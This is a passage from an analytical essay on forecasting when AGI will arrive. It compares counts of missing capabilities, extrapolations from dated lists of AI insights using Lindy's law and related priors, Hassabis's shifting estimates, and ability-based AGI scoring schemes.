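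He also thought agency and long-range coherence were separate gaps, because models could fail at agency in very short tasks. His evidence was a set of puzzles by Colin Fraser, who posts tests of language models online. In one puzzle, a folder contains numbered files, one of which holds a password while the rest are empty. The model learns that if a file is empty, every file with a lower number is empty too. If the last file were empty, all the others would be too, so the password must be in the last file. Each command costs a dollar, so the model should open that file first. The reasoning models Erdil had seen opened files at random until they found the password.

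In another puzzle, there are ten files, the password is in a random one, and finding it earns three dollars. Opening files until you find the password costs $5.50 on average, so the best choice is not to play. Most models played anyway. These examples date from early 2025, and Erdil expected developers to fix any puzzle that people pointed out. He was worried because new puzzles, no harder for a person, kept replacing the old ones.

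A forecast can become much longer if the list of missing competences grows. Suppose three are missing today and each advance reveals, on average, half of another one. The first three advances reveal 1.5 more, those reveal 0.75, and so on, for a total of six. At three years each, the six would take 18 years, which is close to Erdil's forecast even without a limit on compute. The total rises to nine if each advance reveals two-thirds of another competence, and the list never ends if each reveals a whole one.

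Barnett read the same history more optimistically. Whenever someone proposed a test that models could not pass, they seemed to pass it soon afterwards. On GPQA, he recalled, models went from little better than chance to above the level of human experts within about a year. He also questioned whether the small economic impact so far showed that many capabilities were missing. If a worker needs all of them at once, AI could gain most of them with little visible effect, and gaining the last one would then create a large amount of value. Erdil accepted that nobody can simply extrapolate the economic impact, but he still thought a longer list of missing capabilities was more likely.

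Barnett thought coherence might be very valuable by itself, because nearly all jobs depend on background that a worker builds up over months. Erdil agreed that it could easily bring in trillions of dollars a year, but neither expected it to produce explosive growth without the other capabilities.

### Unhobbling

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, would not count these gaps as missing capabilities. In Patel's summary of his view, language models are already infant AGIs held back by their developers. Developers train the models on text but not on the messages and email of a real workplace, give them only a few minutes' worth of background on a job, and until recently gave them no chance to think before answering. Aschenbrenner calls removing such restrictions "unhobbling", and it should be easier than creating a new kind of intelligence.

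Patel thought recent history supported this. He said that turning a pretrained model into ChatGPT had taken about 1% more compute, and that reasoning had taken similarly little. An extra 1% is about 0.004 orders of magnitude, whereas Besiroglu allows three orders of magnitude for each advance because he includes all the scaling that came before the final step.

Besiroglu replied that someone could have said the same of AlphaZero five years earlier. Patel answered that a developer who wanted to build a reasoning model in 2015 had nothing to start from, whereas developers now had a pretrained model and several ways of adding to it. He suggested that language modelling might have been the big missing piece. Erdil asked what reason there was to believe that.

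The comparison with AlphaZero is weakened by the fact that the language models of 2025 could already do thousands of tasks that nobody had trained them for individually. But AlphaZero is still a reason to doubt that methods that work where success is easy to measure will work elsewhere. Experiments on reasoning models suggest that reinforcement learning can only build on pretraining. If so, whether unhobbling is enough to produce agency may depend on how much of it the training text contains. Erdil noted that many human skills have left very little good data behind. People publish finished reports and programs far more often than a record of the months they spent producing them.

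Mechanize's later essays are closer to Aschenbrenner's view than the interview was. *How to fully automate software engineering*, which Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu published in May 2025, argues that a shortage of realistic environments for reinforcement learning would soon hold back progress. These environments are simulated workplaces with tasks and a way of grading them. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* proposes "replication training", in which a model must reproduce an existing program or one of its features. A computer can grade the attempt because the original program shows what the copy should do, and there is a great deal of software to copy. The company hopes that training on enough of these tasks will do for reinforcement learning what internet text did for GPT-3.

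If this is right, the next advance depends on how quickly people can build environments, and neither version of the count measures that. The founders have a commercial interest in the idea, because Mechanize sells such environments to AI laboratories. Patel disclosed with the interview that he is an investor in the company. In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi rejects the founders' belief that AGI is relatively far off, but thinks founding the company made sense given that belief and their other views.

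### The tests they set

Patel asked what would convince his guests that reasoning had been the last advance needed. Besiroglu wanted to see AI complete tasks that take people a very long time, across many kinds of work and not only in particular software environments. By late 2026, AI had done well on long tasks. In the spring, agents used by an author at Redwood Research had completed months of programming work. The author expected the 50% time horizon to reach years or even decades by the end of the year on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas.

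AI has made less progress on breadth. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) cites findings that, as of April, AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The failure rate has probably fallen since, as several major releases have followed. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, finds that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. The experiments he describes include simulated vending machines, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin considers the difference between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. AI has therefore passed about half of Besiroglu's test, but not the half that matters most for remote work in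 general.

Erdil's second test was to finish an unfamiliar game, and GPT-5.6 Sol's single challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a sequel, does not quite meet it. He had told Barnett that rapid progress on games without a known walkthrough would change his mind more than revenue growth. By that standard, the ARC-AGI-3 results should have changed his mind somewhat, although its games are much smaller than commercial ones.

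The third test was revenue. Besiroglu said that $100 billion for OpenAI, which he gave about a 40% chance, would not surprise him much, but that $500 billion would change his view a good deal. Patel objected that AlphaZero was never going to earn $100 billion, so a system that did must be achieving somebody's goals. Erdil answered that people pay trillions of dollars for oil, and nobody concludes that oil is about to transform the economy again.

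OpenAI's revenue was still below $100 billion a year in late 2026, so it had not passed this test. But the industry had grown far faster than Erdil once expected. In 2023 he thought the leading laboratories might take ten years to reach annual revenues of $30 billion to $100 billion, and by March 2025 he considered this his most informative mistake. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400% at one point in 2026. At that rate, a company would go from $50 billion to $500 billion in about six months, though no company could sustain that rate for long.

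Erdil also complained that computer-use systems could not even book a flight properly. When Patel asked about the end of 2026, Erdil said they would probably manage it by the end of 2025. He did not say how reliable they had to be, so the forecast is hard to score. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol could beat Slay the Spire by operating a computer, which takes many more steps than filling in an airline's booking form. Systems could therefore very probably book flights by late 2026, but the game result is weaker evidence that they could do so by the end of 2025.

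Erdil did not think it would matter much either way. He thought that even travel agents spend only a small part of their time booking things, and that people who expect automation soon tend to mistake one visible task for the whole job. Patel replied that everything else people do on a computer consists of steps like booking a flight. Erdil answered that this was like saying everything people do in life consists of moving parts of their bodies, and that the difficulty lies in combining the steps.

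Erdil also expected one more advance comparable to mathematics or reasoning before the end of the decade, and guessed that it would be long-context performance or multimodal understanding rather than agency. That prediction is still open, but the long software projects of 2026 are the obvious candidate. If they count, his guess about the order was at least partly wrong, because they required a good deal of agency as well as coherence. But he defined agency to include common sense and adapting plans to new circumstances, and models that misread what their users want have not mastered that. Programming has already changed enough to affect his own company, Mechanize, which tells job applicants that they will spend most of their time prompting coding agents because people now write code too slowly.

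Erdil's timelines have shortened considerably. In *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 discussion with Kokotajlo and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, his median estimate for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years away. Cotra's was 13 years and Kokotajlo's was four. In the podcast of March 2025, Erdil said 30 years for any job that people could in principle do remotely, and in his interview and article a month later, he said about 20. Barnett asked whether a forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction should make a larger revision at once. Erdil said he had not changed his mind often enough to conclude that he was biased.

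FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) lists Besiroglu as an exception among forecasters, most of whom moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Everyone it tracks who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 also chose an earlier date. In 2026 Besiroglu still expected only gradual automation over the next one to five years, and thought AI would probably do most of the work in the American economy within one to three decades.

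## Extrapolating from dated lists of discoveries

Besiroglu's three advances were capabilities that AI had gained. Other forecasters count the insights that made such advances possible. An insight usually has a publication date, so it is easier to place on a timeline than a capability that improved gradually. But a forecaster who lists past insights still has to decide how many more insights AI needs. Some guess what share researchers have already found, while others estimate only how long the next one will take.

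### Guessing the share already found

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research group, compiled a list of the major technical insights in the history of AI, going back to Han-dynasty China. An insight qualifies if it seems at least as significant as the LSTM, the recurrent network that the Transformer later displaced. The group assumes that AI progresses by accumulating insights that let a system do more with the same resources, and that more computing power will not be enough without them.

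The group built an interactive forecast on this list. The user guesses what share of the insights needed for AGI researchers have already found, and the model assumes that the rest will arrive at a steady rate. Epoch AI, in a review of AI forecasts, explains that the rate comes from a straight line fitted to the discoveries since 1945. For a single guess, this amounts to:

*Years remaining = (n / r) × (1/f − 1)*

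Here n is the number of insights found so far, r is the number found per year, and f is the share that the user guesses. In the simplest case, researchers made all the discoveries on the list at a constant rate between 1945 and 2018, so n/r is 73 years. Two users could then get very different dates:

- A user who guesses 80% gets 73 × (1/0.8 − 1) = 18 years, or 2036.
- A user who guesses 10% gets 73 × (1/0.1 − 1) = 657 years, or 2675.

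Insights from before 1945 make both dates later, because they add to the number found without adding to the modern rate. If they made up a fifth of the list, n/r would be 91 years and the dates would be 2041 and 2839. As in other counts of this kind, splitting every entry in two doesn't change the dates, so they depend almost entirely on the guess about what share of insights remains.

A user can also enter a range of guesses for the share of needed discoveries already made. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the simplest case gives a chance of t/(73 + t) that AGI arrives within t years of 2018, or 20% by 2036 and 50% by 2091. Another option is a Pareto distribution, in which larger totals are less likely but very large ones remain possible. Epoch AI summarises the model's forecast as a 10% chance of AGI by 2060 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. Those dates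 imply a median guess that researchers have found only about a twentieth of what AGI needs. Epoch AI's staff weighted five forecasting models by how much they trusted them, giving this one 3% and a model based on the brain's computing power 50%.

From 2012, the economist Robin Hanson informally asked experienced AI researchers what share of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous twenty years. The typical answer was 5 to 10%, and hardly anyone had noticed progress speeding up. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

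Specialists probably judge their own subfield better than anyone judges AI as a whole. But Hanson asked only a small number of people, and it is unclear what a tenth of the way to human-level vision would look like. The extrapolation also holds only if the pace stays the same. If a subfield covered 10% of the distance in twenty years, the remaining 90% would take 180 years at a constant pace, but 38 if the pace doubled every decade. Hanson started asking in 2012, the year of AlexNet, so his first respondents looked back on two decades in which deep learning had contributed very little.

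### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander's method does not require guessing the share. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), he responds to the argument that language models can never become AGI, so AGI needs a "new paradigm" and must be a long way off. He accepts for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is needed, but disputes that AGI must therefore be a long way off.

Alexander lists six landmarks on the road to today's language models:

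- neural networks (1950s)
- the multi-layer perceptron, a network with extra layers between input and output (1967)
- modern deep learning (2010)
- the Transformer and the large language model (2017)
- chatbots trained on human feedback (2022)
- chain-of-thought reasoning (2024)

He treats them as a family tree and asks how far back the branch to AGI would split off. He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. Critics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually say the field went wrong at language models. LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. The missing insight might then be about as big as the Transformer or, at most, deep learning itself.

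To estimate how long such an insight will take, Alexander uses *Lindy's law*, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. He applies it to the wait for the next insight of a given size.

The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in that wait, so that the share of the wait already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Suppose *a* years have passed. If more than *t* years remain, the share already over is less than a/(a + t). Since every share is equally likely, the chance of that is simply:

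*Chance of waiting more than t further years = a / (a + t)*

The chance of waiting longer than t is one half when t equals a, so the median remaining wait is as long as the wait so far. The chance is 75% when t is a third of a, which leaves a 25% chance that the insight comes within that time.

| An insight as big as | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
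|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots trained on feedback | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| The Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander's figures are therefore right. He gives a median of nine years and a 25th percentile of three for an insight the size of the Transformer, and a median of 16 and a 25th percentile of five for one the size of deep learning. He emphasises the early end because people who think language models will suffice expect AGI in about three to five years. He says less about the late end, where the same rule gives a 25% chance that the next Transformer-sized insight will take more than 27 years and a 10% chance that it will take more than 81.

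The calculation also allows for only one missing insight. If insights of a given size arrive at random, at a rate that is constant but unknown, the rule extends to several:

*Chance that k insights arrive within t years = (t / (a + t))^k*

If two Transformer-sized insights are missing, the median wait rises from nine years to 22, and the 25th percentile from three years to nine. If three are missing, the median is 35 years. A sceptic who thinks AGI needs two or three new paradigms can accept Lindy's law and still expect a long wait.

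New ideas also take time to develop. ChatGPT appeared five years after the Transformer, but Alexander says most of that time went into scaling up. He expects the leading laboratories to be able to train a very large model with a new design quickly, because they already have enormous computing power.

Lindy's law closely resembles an earlier method for forecasting AGI itself. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) starts by treating each year since the field's founding in 1956 as a failed attempt. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, the chance of t more failures after n failures is (n + 1)/(n + 1 + t). This is Lindy's law with a wait of n + 1 years. With 64 failures by 2020, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year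 and 91% within ten, which Davidson considers far too high. He prefers a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, based on how long other ambitious technologies have taken. That lowers the chance by 2036 to 4%, as if the wait had already lasted 363 years. He also measures attempts by growth in research effort and compute, which brings his central estimate to 8%. Other choices he finds plausible give 1% to 18%. One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of the method, objected that a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability.

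### New ideas or new data

Alexander's landmarks are mostly ideas. The AI researcher Jack Morris argues in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* that the ideas mattered less than the data they made usable. He lists four breakthroughs and credits each to a source of data that developers had not used at scale before:

- deep neural networks (2012): ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs
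- the Transformer and language models (2017–2018): the text of the web
- learning from human feedback (2022): people's judgements of what makes a good answer
- reasoning (2024): tools that can check an answer, such as calculators and compilers

Morris says the methods were old. Language models learn from a measure of prediction error that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the kind of reinforcement learning behind chatbots and reasoning models dates from 1992. He suspects that if nobody had invented the Transformer, developers would have trained LSTMs or some other design on data from the web. He cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different architecture, the state-space model, until it performed about as well as a Transformer trained on the same data.

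That experiment suggests that two designs can learn about the same amount from one dataset, but the compute they need to learn it matters too. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of 2023, an LSTM would have needed 352 times as much compute as a Transformer. With compute growing fivefold a year, developers would have needed more than three and a half extra years to make up the difference. On that estimate, the Transformer brought the language models of 2023 forward by several years, but they would have been possible without it. Patel and Han's experiments also support Morris's view, since newer data saved more compute than newer designs did.

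His list leaves out AlphaZero's self-play. Self-play is another source of data, so it would fit his argument well enough, but adding it as a fifth breakthrough would change the average interval between breakthroughs, which is four years on his list.

Counting data sources is useful to a forecaster because unused data already exists and people can look for it, whereas nobody can list the ideas that researchers have not had yet. Morris, writing in 2025, suggests video, with about 500 hours uploaded to YouTube every minute, or the cameras and sensors of robots. If those were the last two sources needed, his average interval would put the second one eight years away. But they may not be enough, because video might teach a model a lot about how objects move and nothing about how to run a six-month project. Morris does not claim to know which abilities either source would bring.

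### What gets onto a list

Morris and Alexander largely agree on the past decade, partly because both worked backwards from the same products. Alexander lists only discoveries that led to modern language models. A similar list made in the mid-1980s would probably have contained the discoveries that led to expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists, and might have left out neural networks altogether. Anyone who used it to estimate how many discoveries remained would have been extrapolating from the wrong line of research.

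People also disagree about which past discoveries were important. A researcher who wanted an independently compiled list asked an online forum *What were the biggest discoveries / innovations in AI and ML*. One reply named only two, the use of graphics chips and a technique for efficiently working out how to adjust every parameter in a network. Neither is on Alexander's list or Morris's. Other readers suggested Deep Blue, AlexNet and GPT-2, and one thought AlphaGo and AlphaZero should share an entry.

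How much such choices matter depends on the method. The Median Group's straight line uses every discovery since 1945, so a cluster of missing entries in one decade would change its slope. Lindy's law uses only the date of the latest insight of the relevant size, so Alexander could add a dozen discoveries from before 2017 without changing his estimate of nine years. But his estimate is very sensitive to how he ranks the recent entries. Someone who considers chain-of-thought reasoning as important as the Transformer would count two years since the last such insight instead of nine, and get a median of two more years until the next.

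Recent discoveries are also the hardest to rank. The Transformer was introduced in 2017 as a better and cheaper translation system, and its wider importance took several years to become obvious. An equally important idea from 2023 might still look like a minor technical paper today. If so, the wait that Alexander measures is already over, and his estimate is too late. Similarly, if the compilers of a list like the Median Group's overlook recent insights whose value is not yet clear, the line flattens and the forecast date moves later.

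A dated list can just as easily make recent breakthroughs seem too frequent. The gaps on Alexander's list shrink from 43 years, between 1967 and 2010, to seven, five and two. Progress may have sped up that much, but the entries for 2022 and 2024 are ways of training a language model that already existed, and a historian in 2050 might well fold both into the entry for 2017. A forecaster who averaged the last three gaps would run into this problem, but Alexander largely avoids it because he bases his estimates on the two older and larger landmarks.

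Another worry is that researchers find the easier insights first. Alexander answers that fields tend to add researchers as discoveries get harder, and that the two effects usually cancel out, leaving the interval between discoveries roughly constant. AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented rate, and he expects AI systems to add to their number. He therefore regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait.

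The size of this effect depends on what an insight requires. Suppose an insight takes a certain amount of work, regardless of how many years that takes, and the number of researchers has grown by 20% a year since 2017 and will keep growing at that rate. Applying Lindy's law to work instead of time then gives a median wait of just over three years for the next Transformer-sized insight. Davidson found something similar, with estimates two to four times as high when he measured attempts by research effort or compute instead of calendar years.

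But the advantage disappears if each insight takes much more work than the one before. Alexander has evidence that the field is growing fast but none on how quickly the problems are getting harder, so his evidence doesn't establish an "upper bound". Epoch AI says the Median Group's straight-line extrapolation could be too optimistic if researchers have been making the easiest discoveries first, or too pessimistic if more investment speeds up discovery.

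### Whether anyone can know how many remain

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested that one or two breakthroughs are missing. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that anyone can make such a judgement. When a commenter in an online discussion of AGI forecasts proposed that one could sensibly ask how likely it was that AGI was two insights away, rather than one or many, Benson-Tilsen replied that he had no idea how anybody could do that.

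People can imagine scenes, remember past ones and picture events from another person's position. To the commenter, models that generate moving three-dimensional scenes seemed like a simple version of this ability and one of the last few pieces of AGI. Benson-Tilsen compared adding such a model to a larger system with writing an image-recognition program's filters by hand, which became obsolete once networks could learn the filters themselves. He thought that human imagination probably follows from some more general ability, and that the power comes from that ability.

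If he is right, a list of missing pieces may be too long, because several items could be by-products of a single discovery that nobody has made. The list may also be incomplete, since researchers could build every item separately and still lack the general ability.

Benson-Tilsen also objects to forecasts with two peaks, in which AGI arrives either before about 2030 or much later. He accepts that the chance of AGI in a given year might be high now and fall later, if the current approach fails. But he thinks it should fall gradually, because insights take varying amounts of time to put into practice and each may lead to smaller ones with their own delays. A sharp drop would make sense only if a forecaster had one specific method in mind and knew that nothing similar would work if it failed. He says nobody has given him a convincing account of that kind.

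Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the history of computing, which they describe as a *ladder of generality*. Each rung reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task. With programmable computers, a new task required new software instead of a new machine. Machine learning replaced much of the programming with examples, pretrained models reduced the number of examples needed, and with chatbots a plain request is often enough. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that researchers on each rung have been very bad at predicting how far that rung would take them, what the next one would be and when they would reach it. Language models could be near the top of the ladder or some way below it.

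Forecasters have done better at predicting progress on a single rung. Yamashita's extrapolation for Go was one year off, and scaling laws predict a language model's loss quite accurately. These successes do not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, because neither required foreseeing a new method. They do suggest that the number of remaining rungs matters less if the current one turns out to be enough for broad automation.

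Ignorance about the number does not make AGI distant, but it does widen the forecast. With Transformer-sized insights and a wait of nine years so far, the extended version of Lindy's law gives these chances of having everything within ten years:

| Insights missing | Chance of finding them all within ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 5 | 4% |

A forecaster who considers every number from one to five equally likely gets 21%. Davidson had the same problem when he tried versions of his model in which AGI required several separate achievements. These versions gave about the same probability for 2036 as his simpler ones because he made no assumption about how many of the achievements were already complete in 2020. Dividing the goal into parts adds information only if somebody can tell which parts are done.

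Alexander has a further argument that does not depend on the number. He thinks laboratories have little reason to risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, after which progress resumes from where it left off at the same pace. This assumes that the missing insight is already among the proposals. Computer vision is only a partial precedent, because its main ideas waited decades for hardware, and a laboratory that already has the hardware could still be missing the idea. When Alexander wrote, language models were still improving with scale, so laboratories had not yet needed to find out whether the existing proposals were enough.

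## Which human abilities AI still lacks

Benson-Tilsen's doubts apply to the view of Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and ran it until August 2026. Hassabis thinks AGI needs at most one or two more insights, and he names the abilities they would have to provide. Other researchers have taken their lists of abilities from psychologists' tests of human intelligence, so they can score a model on each one instead of just calling it missing.

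### One or two more breakthroughs

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, including the creativity that produced general relativity. That is a much higher bar than broad automation, since very few jobs require a new theory of physics. He raised it further in January 2026 by adding the physical skill of elite athletes. In that interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he described five gaps:

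- Continual learning, meaning that a system gains lasting knowledge while in use. Developers train today's models and then freeze them, so a chatbot that looks something up for a user has learned nothing from it the next day.
- Better memory, which would keep what is important and drop the rest.
- Long-term reasoning and planning. A student may spend four years on a degree for the sake of a better job in ten years' time, while current models plan only over short periods.
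- World models, which represent how objects, liquids and causes behave, so that a system can imagine the results of a plan. Hassabis sees video generators as an early version, because a realistic clip of ten or twenty seconds takes some grasp of physics.
- Invention, such as proposing an important conjecture instead of proving one that somebody else proposed.

The list of gaps is longer than the count of missing breakthroughs because Hassabis uses "breakthrough" to mean an insight, and one insight could close several gaps. A good world model, for instance, would also help with planning. He thinks larger versions of existing methods might close some of the other gaps without any new idea. In January he leaned towards thinking that one or two insights were still missing. By April, in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, he put the odds that any were missing at about 50–50.

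Kantrowitz (2025) had asked Hassabis much the same question a year earlier, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*. He named reasoning, hierarchical planning (splitting a large goal into smaller ones), long-term memory, consistency and invention. Reasoning models improved a great deal over the following year, and by 2026 he named long-term reasoning rather than reasoning in general. He also put continual learning first, but the list otherwise hardly changed. According to Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, he told an audience in Delhi that a model can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still get elementary maths wrong if someone words the question differently.

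His estimated dates changed more than his list of missing abilities. The later estimates come from McDowell (2026), a transcript of his conversation at Stanford, and from Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a profile based on an interview that autumn.

| Date | Hassabis's estimate for AGI | In calendar years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | three to five years | 2028–2030 | Kantrowitz |
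| January 2026 | five to ten years | 2031–2036 | Kantrowitz |
| February 2026 | five to eight years | 2031–2034 | Business Standard |
| April 2026 | around 2030 | 2030 | Y Combinator |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 | McDowell |
| October 2026 | two to three years | 2028–2029 | Mint |

The October range is almost the same as the one Hassabis gave 21 months earlier, so the long estimates from the winter of 2025–26 are the exceptions. Yet in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he says his view has not changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted AGI in about twenty years. In a World Economic Forum discussion at Davos, in the same week as the five-to-ten-year estimate, he also stood by an earlier forecast of a 50% chance by the end of the decade. The two don't fit well together, but he may have been using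 different definitions of AGI, since he gave the longer estimate just after adding athletic skill to the requirements.

In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), Gary Marcus compares Hassabis's January and May statements and agrees with those from January. He expects no AGI this decade, for the reasons Hassabis gave in January. But those reasons are mostly about the abilities of Einstein, Picasso and athletes, and a system could fall short of all three and still do most office work.

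Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes part of Hassabis's growing confidence to progress with agents. It also reports that he admitted choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject seriously, which is a reason not to read too much into a change of a year or two in his forecast. In any case, the October dates are hard to reconcile with a missing insight, because by Alexander's rule of thumb an idea as big as the Transformer has only about a 25% chance of turning up within three years. Hassabis must think either that no idea of that size is missing or that researchers will now find one much faster than before.

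### Whether language models are the right base

Yann LeCun wants world models too, but he doesn't think developers will get them by extending language models. He argues that text contains too little about how the physical world behaves, and that a system should learn from video and other sensory data by predicting an abstract summary of what happens next rather than every detail. Hassabis rejects the idea that language models are a dead end. He is sure that large pretrained models will be a key component of AGI and is unsure only whether they will be all of it. DeepMind builds its world model, Genie, on top of Gemini.

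The two men therefore agree on much of what is missing but disagree about where to start. This affects the count of remaining breakthroughs, because if LeCun is right, developers will have to rebuild some of language models' existing abilities on a different base.

Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the main scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how much models could learn from internet text without acting in the world, which is evidence against LeCun's view. He suspects that language carries more information about the world than linguists supposed, and that human raters add a little more when they approve or reject a model's answers. This is a good reason to expect further surprises from text, but a weaker reason to expect text to teach the skills that, as Erdil noted, leave little good data behind.

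Most researchers shared some of LeCun's doubts in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field and received 475 responses, mostly from academics. In the survey, 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The question was only whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, though many people have quoted the figure as a vote against language models. Someone who believed that AGI needed a language model plus one new method for memory would also have answered "unlikely". Hassabis, who leaned toward that view a year later, might have done the same. The meaning of "current approaches" was also changing. OpenAI had released o1 only a few months before, and a respondent could reasonably have counted reinforcement learning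 for reasoning as either current or new. The survey shows that few academics expected scale alone to be enough, but not how many further ideas they thought necessary or how long they expected to wait.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, comes close to saying that known methods will suffice. At Davos he stood by his forecast that a model would match Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027, or not long after, and he named no missing ability. He expected models that are good at coding and AI research to help build their successors, each in less time than the last. Making chips and training models would still take time, so the process might need a few years, but he said "it's very hard for me to see how it could take longer than that."

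Amodei's argument allows that AI may still lack some human abilities. If AI systems can do AI research, they can look for the remaining insights, and the number of them matters much less. Hassabis, on the same stage, was less sure that AI systems could keep improving AI without people involved. He said that code and mathematics are easy to check, whereas a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment.

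Google now makes a claim similar to Amodei's. In *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, Mathur (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis's successor, attributes the recent leap in Google's models to AI's contribution to its own development. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but METR reached a comparable conclusion about Anthropic. Neither his claim nor METR's conclusion shows AI producing the kind of insight that Hassabis thinks may be missing.

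### A score for ten abilities

Lists like Hassabis's don't show whether a model is halfway to good long-term planning or has hardly started. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and many colleagues tried to measure such progress in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and test for it with tasks adapted from psychology.

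The categories come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving many different tests to large numbers of people and looking at which scores tended to rise and fall together. For example, people who are good at remembering one kind of list are usually good at remembering others, so the theory groups those skills into a broader ability. The theory has more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as visual processing in the middle, and general intelligence at the top.

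According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard classification of human abilities has 16 broad categories. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell, touch and movement, and rearranged the rest into ten domains. Each domain is worth ten points, and they count a system with all 100 as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
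|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models. At that pace, the other 43 points would take until early 2029, but 23 of them are in long-term storage, retrieval and speed, which gained nothing over that period. The domains that did improve can add only 20 more points, so the total must level off unless the other three start to improve. Models have improved since GPT-5, probably most in reasoning and vision, which would leave fewer than 20 points to gain there.

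The total also doesn't show how much a single zero can matter. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, whether the tenth was long-term storage or mathematics. But a person who couldn't do any mathematics could still hold many jobs, while one who forgot each working day overnight could hold very few.

Reynolds (2025) makes the same objection in *From Checklists to Clusters*, using processing speed as the example. A 90% score on processing speed adds nine points to the total even if the system can't retain anything, and Reynolds doubts that anyone would call such a system generally intelligent. He drafted the paper with much help from three chatbots, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

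One remedy is to change the average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure that takes account of how balanced the abilities are, in place of the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean shows why the choice matters. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole score zero:

*Geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)*

Under the geometric mean, GPT-5 scores 0% instead of 57%. If its long-term storage score rose from 0 to 1 out of 10, its arithmetic mean would rise to 58% and its geometric mean to 49%. That 49-point gain seems too large for a memory that is still very poor. A missing ability reduces the geometric mean to zero, while a barely working one lowers it only moderately, and no real job depends on abilities in that way. A forecaster would want to weight each ability by how much work depends on it, but psychological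 theory doesn't provide those weights.

The overall score depends on how abilities are divided into domains as well as on how the domain scores are averaged. The 16-ability version of Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues split them into two domains, which doubles the weight of GPT-5's weakest area. Merging them and averaging over nine domains would raise its score from 57% to 61%.

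*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory and gets a very different scale. It uses four cognitive domains and one for sensing and movement, scores each as 0, 0.5 or 1, and gives the last domain half of the total weight because of the body's importance in human thought:

*Generality = 0.5 × average of the four cognitive scores + 0.5 × sensorimotor score*

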